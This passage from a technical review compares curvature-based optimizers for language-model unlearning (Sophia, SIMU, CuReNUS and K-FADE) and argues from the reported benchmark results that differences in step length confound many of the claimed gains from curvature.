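The score rises as the steps get shorter. $\gamma$ changes only from 1.1 to 1.2, which can hardly matter when the cap sets nearly every step. The three runs also differ in adapter rank and batch size, so they don't establish a cause, but Kudelya and Shirnin describe the configurations as more or less aggressive, which fits step size better than curvature.

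Lacuna Inc.'s best score of 0.254 is well below the winner's 0.706 and the fifth-placed team's 0.326. It comes ninth of 11 teams in the organizers' table, which is sorted by performance on the 7B model. Its membership score of zero means that the attack could perfectly separate forget examples from unseen ones. Most other teams also scored close to zero.

Among the baselines, GradDiff scored 0.243 and NPO 0.188. Gradient ascent scored 0.394, but only because it severely damaged the model, which had a task aggregate of zero and an MMLU accuracy of 0.269, close to guessing. The organizers ran their baselines at a single learning rate for ten epochs, and their NPO loss had no retain term, so LIBU's narrow lead over GradDiff is weak evidence for its optimizer. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, also used adapters, with GradDiff and a large resampled retain set. The organizers mention no curvature estimate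 in their description of that system.

Kudelya and Shirnin report no ablations that separate LIBU's phases or replace Sophia with AdamW. They say the components worked better together in preliminary runs, but they give no figures and leave the ablations to future work. The adapters are another confound because they limit how many weights any optimizer can change.

### How SIMU chooses what to train

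*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025), presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on constrained optimization, restricts Sophia to part of the network. Its premise is that many facts are stored in the model's MLP layers, which transform each token's representation separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens.

The method first scores each neuron at the output of an MLP layer. For forget sample $i$, let $\beta_i$ be the neuron's normal activation and $L_i(a)$ the loss on the correct next token when the activation is set to $a$. SIMU raises the activation from near zero to $\beta_i$ in $m$ equal steps and adds up the gradients:

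$$\text{Att} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_i\, L_i'\!\left(\tfrac{j}{m}\beta_i\right).$$

For each sample, this approximates $L_i(\beta_i) - L_i(0)$, the change in loss from switching the neuron on. A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest score in its layer.

The printed formula seems to select the wrong neurons. If switching on a neuron raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls by 1.39 and the neuron's score is about −1.39. The rule selects high positive scores, which belong to neurons that hinder recall. The code may well reverse the sign. Either way, a control with randomly chosen neurons would have shown whether the selection matters.

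In the second step, SIMU runs Sophia with the GradDiff loss on the attention layers and the weights feeding the critical neurons, and freezes everything else. It also stops updating the gradient and curvature averages for frozen neurons.

### SIMU against SOUL

The table compares Sophia applied to the full network, as in SOUL, with SIMU. LUME is the benchmark used in the SemEval task. Each pair of scores lists full-network Sophia first and SIMU second, and overlap is measured with ROUGE.

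| Task, model | Critical neurons | Forget accuracy | Forget overlap | Retain accuracy | Retain overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, LLaMA2-7B | 722 of 131,072 | 10.25% / 20.00% | 0.022 / 0.024 | 72.25% / 78.00% | 0.596 / 0.669 |
| TOFU, OLMo-1B | 29,554 of 32,768 | 22.75% / 10.25% | 0.008 / 0.003 | 78.00% / 75.50% | 0.761 / 0.762 |
| LUME, LLaMA2-7B | 1,870 of 131,072 | 0% / 0% | 0.019 / 0.003 | 62.12% / 71.49% | 0.771 / 0.830 |
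| LUME, OLMo-1B | 23,089 of 32,768 | 0% / 0% | 0.006 / 0.002 | 84.99% / 85.40% | 0.924 / 0.937 |

On TOFU with LLaMA2-7B, SIMU forgot less and retained more than full Sophia, and their aggregate scores were nearly tied at 0.7963 and 0.7957. These full-Sophia figures match SOUL's published results in every digit, so they probably come from the SOUL paper. SOUL used a batch size of 1 and took 2,000 steps, whereas the SIMU paper lists a batch size of 16, which gives 125 steps. If SIMU's own run used that batch size, the two runs differed in more than the mask, because SIMU's weights could move at most a sixteenth as far as SOUL's.

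The LUME comparison with LLaMA2-7B is better evidence. Both runs used the same learning rate, retain weight, batch size and number of epochs, and SIMU retained clearly more without forgetting less. But both runs pushed the forget scores almost to zero, and at that level a change in step length can protect the retain set without visibly reducing forgetting. Unlearning also went too far on this benchmark. In the sample outputs from OLMo-1B, full Sophia answered forget questions with "his his his" and SIMU with "161616". SIMU also put a stray "16" into a street name that the model should have kept.

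### Fewer weights, shorter steps

Although SIMU emphasizes critical neurons, it still trains about a third of LLaMA2-7B, and those neurons account for only 0.4 percent of the trained weights. The rest are the model's roughly 2.1 billion attention weights. Each MLP neuron has 11,008 incoming weights, so the 722 critical neurons on TOFU add only 8 million. Most of the benefit probably comes from freezing the MLP layers rather than from finding the right neurons in them.

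The mask also shortens each step. If nearly every trained weight takes a sign step of size $\eta$, the whole step has length $\eta$ times the square root of the number of trained weights. Training only 32 percent of the weights therefore makes the step 57 percent as long at the same learning rate. The SIMU team did not run the obvious control, which is full Sophia with its learning rate cut to 57 percent of its original value.

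Their threshold experiment, on OLMo-1B with LUME, supports the case for freezing. As they raised $t$ from 0.1 to 1.0, fewer neurons counted as critical and retention improved, except for a drop at 0.5. At $t = 1$, the printed rule selects no neurons, since no score can exceed the layer's maximum. The team also compared masks that excluded or included neurons important to the retain set. Including them gave slightly better results, but the team describes the difference as not quite significant. The number of frozen neurons seems to matter more than which ones are frozen.

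The result for OLMo-1B on TOFU doesn't fit this explanation neatly. SIMU trained fewer weights than full Sophia but forgot more, and it lost 2.5 points of retain accuracy. If both runs used the listed settings, longer steps can't explain the extra forgetting, so either the frozen layers changed the direction of the update in some useful way or the gap varies from run to run. The paper reports no repeated seeds.

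Agarwal and colleagues suggest that updating only some of the weights limits the errors of an approximate Hessian. This is partly plausible, because a diagonal estimate ignores interactions between weights, and fewer of those interactions matter when fewer weights move. But freezing one weight doesn't make the squared gradient of another a better measure of that other weight's curvature. The same mask would also limit the damage from AdamW's steps.

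No experiment combines the mask with AdamW. The first-order baselines train the full network, always with a retain weight of 0.3, while every Sophia run uses 2. The lower weight could explain the baselines' worst failure, on TOFU with OLMo-1B, where accuracy on world facts fell from 48.71 percent to 0.85 percent under the first-order optimizer and to 38.46 percent under full Sophia. Because the retain weights differ so much, this comparison is weak evidence about curvature.

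### Sophia and AdamW with tuned learning rates

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Spectral Unlearning*. Their main subject is a family of optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a unit, but they include AdamW and Sophia as baselines. They ran both on TOFU with two Llama 3.2 models, using the same losses and retain weights, ten epochs and three seeds. They tuned the learning rate separately in each case over a grid of nine values. The losses were GradDiff, NPO and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction.

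The score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, where privacy means that membership attacks succeed as often against the unlearned model as against a retrained one. Each cell lists AdamW first and Sophia second.

| Loss | 1B, forget 10% | 1B, forget 5% | 3B, forget 10% | 3B, forget 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
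| RMU | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.73 |

Sophia is ahead of AdamW in seven cells, behind in four and tied in one. Its average is 0.64 against AdamW's 0.61, but AdamW would be slightly ahead without three cells: GradDiff on the larger model at 10 percent, and NPO at 5 percent on both models.

Step size is a plausible explanation for all three. In both NPO cells, the selected learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Sophia and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for AdamW. In the NPO cells at 10 percent, AdamW had the higher rate and the scores were almost equal. Choi and colleagues attribute AdamW's weak NPO result at 5 percent to slow convergence within the fixed number of epochs. When they let the NPO runs continue, AdamW and Sophia both approached the performance of the best matrix-based optimizer. It is puzzling that the rate selected for AdamW on the shorter task was so low, since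 the grid included higher ones.

In the GradDiff cell, both optimizers ended up with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and AdamW produced very little forgetting. As in SOUL's result on TOFU, Sophia could have taken longer steps at the same nominal rate. The next rate on the grid was twice as high. For the 5 percent task on the same model, Choi and colleagues added two intermediate rates, and one of them, $7 \times 10^{-6}$, was Sophia's best. They tried no intermediate rates for the 10 percent task, so the grid may have lacked a rate at which AdamW would cause enough forgetting without too much damage.

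Sophia's worst result is consistent with this. With RMU on the smaller model at 10 percent, Sophia's learning rate was again twice AdamW's, and utility fell to 0.36, compared with 0.56 for AdamW.

Choi and colleagues kept SOUL's $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ and refreshed the curvature estimate every ten steps. On the smaller model, forgetting 5 percent took about 63 steps, so the estimate was refreshed six or seven times. The cap probably determined the size of most steps. If so, even this tuned comparison is largely between AdamW and sign steps.

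## Repeated Newton steps with a bound on their length: CuReNUS

Sophia limits how far each weight can move in a step. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) limit the length of the whole step instead. Their algorithms, CuReNU and its cheaper variant CuReNUS, minimize the ordinary training loss on the retain set and use no forgetting loss. The experiments test repeated curvature steps under a different objective from SOUL's, so the results don't carry over directly to GradDiff or NPO.

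Zou and colleagues take their Newton steps on the same kind of loss, which has a minimum the steps can approach. But a large model may fit the retained data equally well whether or not it has seen the forget set, so a low retain loss doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. Bui and colleagues accept that matching the retrained model's loss is only a necessary condition for unlearning. They also say that including a small negated gradient from the forget set helps the model escape its starting point. Including it would amount to using a forgetting loss, and they don't specify which of their runs, if any, did so.

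### Why Newton steps explode

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the loss's curvature along one direction in weight space. In a trained network most of these directions are almost flat. Bui and colleagues computed the full Hessian of an image classifier with 20,728 weights, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and found many eigenvalues at or near zero. The number of nonzero eigenvalues fell during training. The eigenvalues they estimated for Llama-2-7B on TOFU also clustered around zero, and some were negative.

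A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is degenerate, meaning that it has no inverse. One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which skips directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Another is damping, which raises every eigenvalue by $\mu$. If $g_i$ is the gradient's component along direction $i$ and $k_i$ is the eigenvalue there, the length of the damped step satisfies

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{(k_i + \mu)^2}.$$

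Suppose the gradient has a component of 0.4 along each of two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0. With $\mu = 0.001$, the step moves the weights by 0.04 along the curved direction and by 400 along the flat one. The pseudo-inverse would not move the weights along the flat direction, but it would move them by 4,000 if that direction's curvature were 0.0001 instead of 0.

Bui and colleagues measured step lengths on the FashionMNIST classifier, where the task was to forget one whole class:

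| Method | Step length | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 85.96% | 89.86% |
| Retraining | | 0.00% | 91.21% |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 3,709 ± 3,365 | 1.44% | 8.86% |
| Newton, damping 0.001 | 839 ± 743 | 0.52% | 10.07% |
| CuReNU | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 1.37% | 88.65% |
| CuReNUS | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.14% | 90.88% |
| Gradient descent | not reported | 84.69% | 90.12% |

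The two conventional Newton methods left the classifier guessing. (The step lengths are best read as orders of magnitude. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, give the same four figures while discussing the removal of a random subset.)

Comparing lightly damped Newton with CuReNU isolates the effect of step length unusually well, because both use the full Hessian and the gradient of the retain loss, and CuReNU took only one step here. They differ in how much damping they add, and one step was about 2,300 times as long as the other. With the same curvature information, step length decided whether the model remained usable.

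### Letting the step choose its damping

CuReNU sets the damping with cubic regularization, a method from optimization theory. It adds a penalty on the cube of the step's length to the quadratic approximation that Newton's method minimizes:

$$\ell_r(\theta) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta + \tfrac{L}{6}\|\Delta\|^3.$$

Here $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, $g$ its gradient and $H$ its Hessian. The constant $L$ is chosen so that the Hessian changes by at most $Ld$ over a distance $d$. The error of the quadratic approximation is then at most $\tfrac{L}{6}\|\Delta\|^3$, so the expression above is never below the true loss, and a step that lowers this expression must also lower the true loss.

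Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = -\left(H + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|\, I\right)^{-1} g.$$

This is a damped Newton step with $\mu = \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|$, so longer steps receive more damping. The length appears on both sides, which means the algorithm has to search for it:

1. Start with the smallest $\mu$ that makes every eigenvalue of $H + \mu I$ positive.
2. Compute the step and its length.
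3. Compare that length with $2\mu/L$, the length that would justify this much damping.
4. If the step is too long, raise $\mu$ and repeat.

Raising $\mu$ shortens the step and increases the length it is compared with, so the two meet at a single value.

In the example with curvatures of 10 and 0, taking $L = 5$ gives a damping of about 1. The weights move by 0.036 along the curved direction and 0.4 along the flat one, instead of 400. Along a completely flat direction with gradient $g$, the length works out as $\sqrt{2|g|/L}$. A gradient four times as large therefore makes the step only twice as long. (Fisher Removal's damping, by contrast, is fixed, while K-FADE normalizes its steps.)

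Bui and colleagues used $L = 5$ for the FashionMNIST classifier. A step length of 0.36 then corresponds to a damping of 0.9, which is 900 times the value in the lightly damped run. (Their pseudocode uses a different constant, which would make the damping 3.6.) With a damping of 0.9, the step along any direction with a curvature well below 0.9 is about 1.1 times the gradient. CuReNU therefore behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.1 along most directions and takes shorter steps along those with the highest curvature.

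Bui and colleagues say the method finds the best damping without manual tuning, but it still requires a choice of $L$. They used 5, 50, 80 and 400 on their four datasets. They guess a value, raise it if the run fails to converge, and otherwise keep it or try a lower one. They report similar results across a range of values, so $L$ may be easier to set than a learning rate, but it still controls the step length.

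### The stochastic version

CuReNU needs the full Hessian $H$. On the FashionMNIST classifier it took 6,355 seconds, while retraining from scratch took 61 seconds. CuReNUS avoids forming $H$ by using Hessian-vector products. To compute $Hv$ for a vector $v$, it computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the result.

Each outer step of CuReNUS draws one small batch of retain examples for the gradient and another for the Hessian. It also adds a random vector of length 0.1 to the gradient, in case the gradient has no component along the direction in which the loss curves downwards most strongly. Then it builds up the step by gradient descent on the approximation, starting from $\Delta = 0$:

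$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \eta\,(g + H\Delta).$$

After a fixed number of these inner steps, five in the main experiments, it adds $\Delta$ to the weights and draws new batches.

The formula printed in the paper has no cubic term, but the pseudocode includes one by adding $L\|\Delta\|\Delta$ inside the brackets, which is twice the derivative of the penalty. The pseudocode also has a separate branch for large gradients, described below.

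### What five inner steps can do with curvature

The paper doesn't include the following calculation, which leaves out the cubic term at first. Along a direction with curvature $k$, each inner step multiplies the remaining distance to the Newton solution by $1 - \eta k$. After $S$ inner steps, the total movement is

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta k)^S}{k}$$

times the gradient, in the downhill direction. When $\eta k S$ is small, this is close to $S\eta$ times the gradient, which is what $S$ gradient steps would give if the gradient never changed.

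On TOFU, CuReNUS used $\eta = 0.001$ and $S = 5$. Without curvature, the movement would be 0.005 for each unit of gradient.

| Curvature $k$ | Movement after five inner steps | Full Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00499 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00490 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.00410 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |

Curvature shortens the movement by 10 percent at $k \approx 53$ and by half at $k \approx 356$. Along much flatter directions, the inner loop amounts to a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.005. This step falls far short of the Newton solution, which is also why it doesn't become extremely large. On the FashionMNIST classifier, where $\eta$ was 0.01, the corresponding curvatures are about 5 and 36.

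Even along steep directions, the effect isn't specific to second-order methods. For a short step $\Delta$, $g + H\Delta$ is approximately the gradient at the new weights $\theta + \Delta$. Five ordinary gradient steps on one batch, recomputing the gradient each time, would therefore follow nearly the same path, because the new gradients reflect the same curvature. CuReNUS uses a separate batch for the Hessian, so the match is exact only on average, and only for a quadratic loss.

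The cubic term barely changes this. Along a flat direction, it shortens the five-step movement by a fraction of about $6L\eta^2\|g\|$. With TOFU's $L = 400$, that is 0.24 percent for a gradient of length 1 and 2.4 percent for one of length 10. The step stays short because the method stops after five small inner steps.

A cubic term this weak could also explain a result in the first version of the 2024 preprint. Bui and colleagues varied $L$ from 20 to 200 on FashionMNIST and saw negligible changes in the stochastic method, although the full method needed a sufficiently large $L$. They suggest that the Hessian changes more slowly on small samples of the data.

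The branch for large gradients behaves differently. If the gradient's length exceeds $\rho^2/L$, where $\rho$ limits how fast the gradient can change, the pseudocode skips the inner loop and takes a Cauchy step. This goes straight down the gradient, for a distance of

$$R = -\frac{c}{L} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{c}{L}\right)^2 + \frac{2\|g\|}{L}},$$

where $c$ is the curvature along the gradient. Curvature affects the length of a Cauchy step but has no influence on its direction. These steps can also be much longer than those of the inner loop. For a gradient of length 1 and $c = 0$, the TOFU settings give a distance of 0.071, about 14 times the inner loop's 0.005.

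Bui and colleagues don't report $\rho$ or how often this branch ran. On TOFU, any gradient longer than 0.25 would trigger it if $\rho$ were 10, and any gradient longer than 25 if $\rho$ were 100. In the August 2024 preprint, every outer step began with a Cauchy step, which the inner loop then refined. CuReNUS may therefore have been gradient descent with an automatic step length for much of its runs.

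### Five rounds on TOFU

The language-model test used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on TOFU through low-rank adapters with 2.1 million trainable weights. Unlearning then ran in five rounds of 80 question-answer pairs each. In each round, CuReNUS took 10 outer steps, using 10 retain examples for each gradient and 5 for each Hessian.

The baselines included SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from its original outputs on the forget set while matching them on the retain set. The gradient descent baseline ran for one epoch on the retain set. The overall score, Tug-of-War, is the product of three terms, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each term is one minus the gap to the retrained model on that set. All figures below are from the last round, with the spread over five random runs. The middle columns show ROUGE word overlap, where the target is the retrained model's value.

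| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.390 ± 0.004 | 0.573 ± 0.034 | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 1.00 |
| Before unlearning | 0.625 ± 0.003 | 0.587 ± 0.008 | 0.716 ± 0.035 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Gradient descent | 0.510 ± 0.018 | 0.809 ± 0.019 | 0.625 ± 0.054 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 0.539 ± 0.033 | 0.542 ± 0.023 | 0.640 ± 0.066 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| CuReNUS | 0.455 ± 0.053 | 0.484 ± 0.045 | 0.706 ± 0.038 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

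CuReNUS has the best overall score, and its lead over SCRUB is larger than the spread in either method's scores. But the untouched model already scores 0.71, so CuReNUS raises the score by 0.09. GradDiff and NPO score below 0.1 because they destroy the model's answers on all three sets.

Gradient descent scores low partly because it fits the retain set better than the retrained model does, which Tug-of-War counts as an error. But CuReNUS is also closer to the retrained model on the forget and test sets.

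Gradient descent raised retain overlap from 0.587 to 0.809, whereas CuReNUS lowered it to 0.484, which is odd because the two methods supposedly minimize the same loss. The pattern was the same when Llama-2 was trained to forget a random tenth of AG-News, a news classification dataset. Gradient descent raised retain accuracy from 95.5 to 97.9 percent, and CuReNUS lowered it to 91.6. Long steps on very small batches or a negated forget gradient could cause this difference. In either case, some of the forgetting on TOFU may be general damage to the model, which lowers word overlap on every set.

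After CuReNUS, a membership inference attack still separated forget examples from test examples almost perfectly, scoring 99.9 out of 100, compared with 100 before unlearning and 87.8 for the retrained model. Because the test questions differ in kind from the forget questions, Bui and colleagues repeated the attack with a better-matched test set. The attack then scored 97.5 on the CuReNUS model, much closer to the original model's 99.0 than to the retrained model's 63.7.

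They also trained all of Llama-2's weights instead of adapters, in a single run. The untouched model scored best overall at 0.67, ahead of CuReNUS at 0.60, gradient descent at 0.54 and SCRUB at 0.51.

CuReNUS took 340 seconds per round on TOFU with adapters, compared with 181 for gradient descent, 179 for SCRUB and 901 for retraining. It also needed the most memory, about 131 GB against SCRUB's 117 GB. On AG-News it took 85 seconds, compared with 4,642 for gradient descent and 6,796 for SCRUB, largely because it samples a few small batches while the other two methods go through the whole retain set. Gradient ascent, which uses only the forget set, took 105 seconds.

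### How far gradient descent moved

In their August 2024 preprint, Bui and colleagues attribute the stochastic method's better forgetting to second-order information. That conclusion requires knowing whether gradient descent moved the weights as far as the stochastic method did, but they don't report how far gradient descent moved them on any task.

The settings give a rough estimate of how far each method moves the model on TOFU. One epoch in batches of 16 takes about 225 to 245 steps, so at the training learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent's learning rates add up to about 0.23. Those in CuReNUS's inner loops add up to 0.05. If gradients had length 1 and always pointed the same way, gradient descent would move the model almost five times as far as CuReNUS. But if CuReNUS took only Cauchy steps along flat directions, it would move the model about 0.7, three times as far as gradient descent.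 An adaptive optimizer such as Adam would change the estimate again. The large rise in retain overlap does at least show that gradient descent moved the model substantially.

The FashionMNIST result is harder to explain. Five epochs of gradient descent left forget accuracy at 84.69 percent, while a single CuReNU step of length 0.36 lowered it to 1.37 percent. If gradient descent used the initial training rate of 0.01 throughout, with the training batch size of 64, its total learning rate was about 42. On a quadratic loss, many small steps with a total learning rate of $T$ move the weights by about $(1 - e^{-kT})/k$ times the gradient in a direction with curvature $k$. The CuReNU step moves them by $1/(k + 0.9)$ times the gradient. For $T = 42$, gradient descent moves the weights further in every direction where the loss curves upwards, so it should have lowered forget accuracy at least as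 much.

One possible reason is that gradient descent continued from the end of the training schedule, which halves the learning rate every 2,000 steps. After 30 epochs the rate would be about 0.0000006, and the model's weights would hardly change. The small change in retain accuracy, from 89.86 to 90.12 percent, is consistent with that. CuReNU's gradient may also have included the negated forget term while gradient descent's didn't, in which case the two methods used different loss functions. The quadratic approximation could also be poor at this distance.

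The paper gives some support to the step-size explanation. When Bui and colleagues varied gradient descent's learning rate in a separate test on FashionMNIST, forget accuracy changed significantly. They take this as a sign that gradient descent is hard to tune. But they tuned the learning rate for most of the other baselines and kept gradient descent at the learning rate used for training, so the main tables don't show how well it could have done with tuning.

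No run rescales the retain gradient at the original weights to a length of 0.36. This would take seconds on a network with 20,728 weights, and comparing the result with CuReNU's step would show whether the Hessian contributes anything beyond the step's length.

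## A few Gauss-Newton steps with richer curvature: K-FADE

McKinney and colleagues come closer than Bui and colleagues to separating the effect of curvature from that of step length. Their method, K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), takes between one and eight large steps, each with a curvature matrix fitted to the retain set. They also replaced that matrix with simpler ones and tried a range of step sizes for each. One of these was the identity matrix, which turns the method into plain gradient ascent.

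### The most forgetting for a fixed change in outputs

K-FADE needs two local approximations. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $G$ the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set. A small weight change $\delta$ raises the forget loss by about $g^\top\delta$. It also shifts the model's outputs on the retain set by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$. The best step is the one that raises the forget loss most for a fixed shift:

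$$\max_\delta\; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^\top G\,\delta = \alpha^2.$$

At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions must be parallel, so $G\delta$ is a multiple of $g$ and $\delta$ is a multiple of $G^{-1}g$. The constraint then fixes the multiple:

$$\delta = \alpha\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}.$$

The step has no separate retain gradient because the KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient at the starting point is also zero. On later steps, K-FADE measures the shift from the current model, not the original, so small drifts can accumulate, and nothing in the update pulls the model back toward the original.

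### What a scalar step size can't imitate

A first-order optimizer could take a step of any length along $g$. To see whether that would be enough, take an arbitrary direction $d$ and scale it until it raises the forget loss by $r$. The predicted shift in retain-set outputs is then

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{d^\top G\, d}{(g^\top d)^2}.$$

Doubling $d$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the length of $d$ cancels and only its direction affects how much damage comes with a given amount of forgetting.

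The two small examples below show how large the difference can be. Every step in them raises the forget loss by 1 under the linear approximation.

| Curvature matrix | Forget gradient | Preconditioner | Step | Predicted output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $(1, 1)$ | none | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 12.6 |
| | | diagonal or full | $(0.01,\ 0.99)$ | 0.50 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $(1, 0)$ | none | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0.50 |
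| | | diagonal | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0.50 |
| | | full | $(1,\ -0.9)$ | 0.095 |

In the first example, the retained behaviour is very sensitive to one weight, but the plain gradient moves both weights equally. The predicted output change is about 25 times as large as with the Gauss-Newton step. A diagonal curvature estimate is enough to avoid this, because the weights don't interact.

In the second example, both weights have a curvature of 1, so a diagonal estimate doesn't help. But the weights affect the outputs in nearly the same way, so raising one while lowering the other leaves the outputs almost unchanged. A step that uses the full matrix takes advantage of this and does about a fifth as much damage. It moves the second weight even though that weight's forget gradient is zero, which neither a diagonal preconditioner nor a change of learning rate can do.

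The Gauss-Newton step is also longer in both examples, at 0.99 against 0.71 and 1.35 against 1. A plain gradient step is always the shortest step that produces a given linear rise in the forget loss. So if a curvature step causes less damage for the same forgetting, it can't be because it moves the weights less, at least while the approximations hold.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The curvature block for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces the block with two matrices of 16.8 million entries each.

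Suppose that a layer turns an input vector $a$ into an output $s = Wa$. The gradient for $W$ on one token is the outer product of $u$, the gradient at the layer's output, with the input $a$. The curvature block averages products of pairs of these gradient entries. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $u$ are statistically independent, in which case the average splits into two factors:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[u u^\top].$$

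If $M$ is the forget gradient arranged in the shape of $W$, multiplying by the inverse block gives $S^{-1} M A^{-1}$. K-FAC still ignores interactions between weight matrices, but within each one it can represent cases like the second example. McKinney and colleagues compute $u$ on answers drawn from the model's own predictions, so they estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix rather than the empirical Fisher.

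EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, improves K-FAC's curvature estimate. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define a rotated set of axes for the weights. K-FAC uses the independence assumption to estimate the curvature along each axis as a product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the axes but makes a second pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one. In the second example, the right axes are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1. A diagonal estimate would be exact on those axes, although it fails on the original weights.

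Choi and colleagues provide some evidence that real language models resemble the second example. During GradDiff unlearning on a 1-billion-weight Llama model, they compared the gradient covariance implied by each optimizer with the measured covariance. AdamW and Sophia had near-zero similarity. SOAP, which runs Adam-style updates on rotated axes, came close to the best similarity that any pair of Kronecker factors could achieve. SOAP also had the best average score in their TOFU comparison, 0.68 against Sophia's 0.64. However, the covariance is that of the unlearning loss, so it doesn't measure what the retain set is sensitive to.

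### The algorithm and its step length

K-FADE divides the forget set into as many parts as there will be steps. For each part it does the following:

1. Fit the K-FAC or EK-FAC factors to the retain set at the current weights.
2. Add damping $\mu$ to the diagonal and invert, which gives $(G + \mu I)^{-1}$.
3. Compute the average forget gradient $g$ on this part of the forget set.
4. Multiply the two to get $r = (G + \mu I)^{-1} g$.
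5. Change the weights by $\alpha\, r / \sqrt{g^\top r}$.

K-FADE changes only the up- and down-projection matrices in the model's MLP layers. These matrices hold 52 percent of the weights in Mistral-7B.

The division in the last step sets the update's length separately from its direction. It makes $\delta^\top (G + \mu I)\,\delta$ equal to $\alpha^2$ for any gradient and damping, so the predicted KL divergence is at most $\alpha^2/2$ per update. Multiplying the forget loss by ten does not change the update. Raising the damping turns the update towards the plain gradient, but doesn't make it tiny as it would in an ordinary damped Newton step. McKinney and colleagues report that this made a fixed $\alpha$ stable over several updates, so they didn't need to tune it at each one.

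They also use very little damping, between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-8}$. The scale of $G$ differs between implementations, so these values aren't directly comparable to the value of 1 that Gu and colleagues used, but they clearly intend the curvature matrix to determine the direction.

The rule fixes the predicted change, but the actual change can be far larger. On WMDP, K-FADE took four steps with $\alpha = 0.002$ and four with $\alpha = 0.005$. Even if all eight had pointed the same way, the quadratic approximation would give a total KL divergence of only about 0.0004. The measured divergence on a set of ordinary instructions was 0.029, about 70 times as much. Those instructions were not the retain set, and the software's way of averaging curvature over tokens may account for part of the gap. But in *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) later tested K-FAC on the retain set itself and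 found that the predicted and measured divergence rose and fell together but on different scales. So $\alpha$ is useful for adjusting the size of a step, but comparisons between methods need the measured output change.

### Changing only the curvature matrix

The main ablation does measure it. McKinney and colleagues took the small language model Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on TOFU, and removed the 10 percent forget set in a single step. They repeated this with different matrices in place of $G$, swept the step size for each, and plotted forget quality, as TOFU officially defines it, against the KL divergence on the retain set.

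| Matrix | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Identity | no curvature, so the step is a rescaled plain gradient |
| Diagonal | one curvature value per weight |
| K-FAC | interactions within each weight matrix |
| EK-FAC | the same, with measured eigenvalues |
| EK-FAC, 900 samples | the same, fitted to part of the retain set |
| EK-FAC, retain and forget sets | the same, but including forget data |

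K-FAC and EK-FAC did about equally well, and both clearly beat the diagonal estimate. The diagonal steps reached a high forget quality once they were long enough, but by then they had considerably damaged retained behaviour and model utility. Since the step length was swept separately for each curvature matrix, a badly chosen step length can't explain the gap. This is the best evidence so far that the direction of a curvature step matters in language-model unlearning.

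The identity matrix is the most direct control for separating the effect of curvature from that of step size. McKinney and colleagues plot its curve but don't discuss it, and their written conclusions compare only the curvature estimates with one another. They show that a richer estimate beats a poorer one at any step length, but they don't say how much the richer estimate gains over using no curvature.

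The diagonal result isn't a perfect stand-in, because its damping could have been too small. All the estimates used a damping of $10^{-10}$ except K-FAC, which used $10^{-8}$. That exception suggests K-FAC did badly with the smaller value, and the diagonal estimate might have needed a larger one too. With almost no damping, a few weights whose estimated curvature is close to zero can dominate the step. The identity arm avoids this problem, since damping only rescales its step and the normalization removes the rescaling.

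The diagonal arm also doesn't reproduce SOUL, because it takes a single uncapped step, whereas SOUL takes thousands of steps and caps the update to nearly every weight. Still, the arm's result suggests that a Sophia-like optimizer would gain less from its curvature estimate than K-FADE does, even if its constants allowed the estimate to determine the step sizes.

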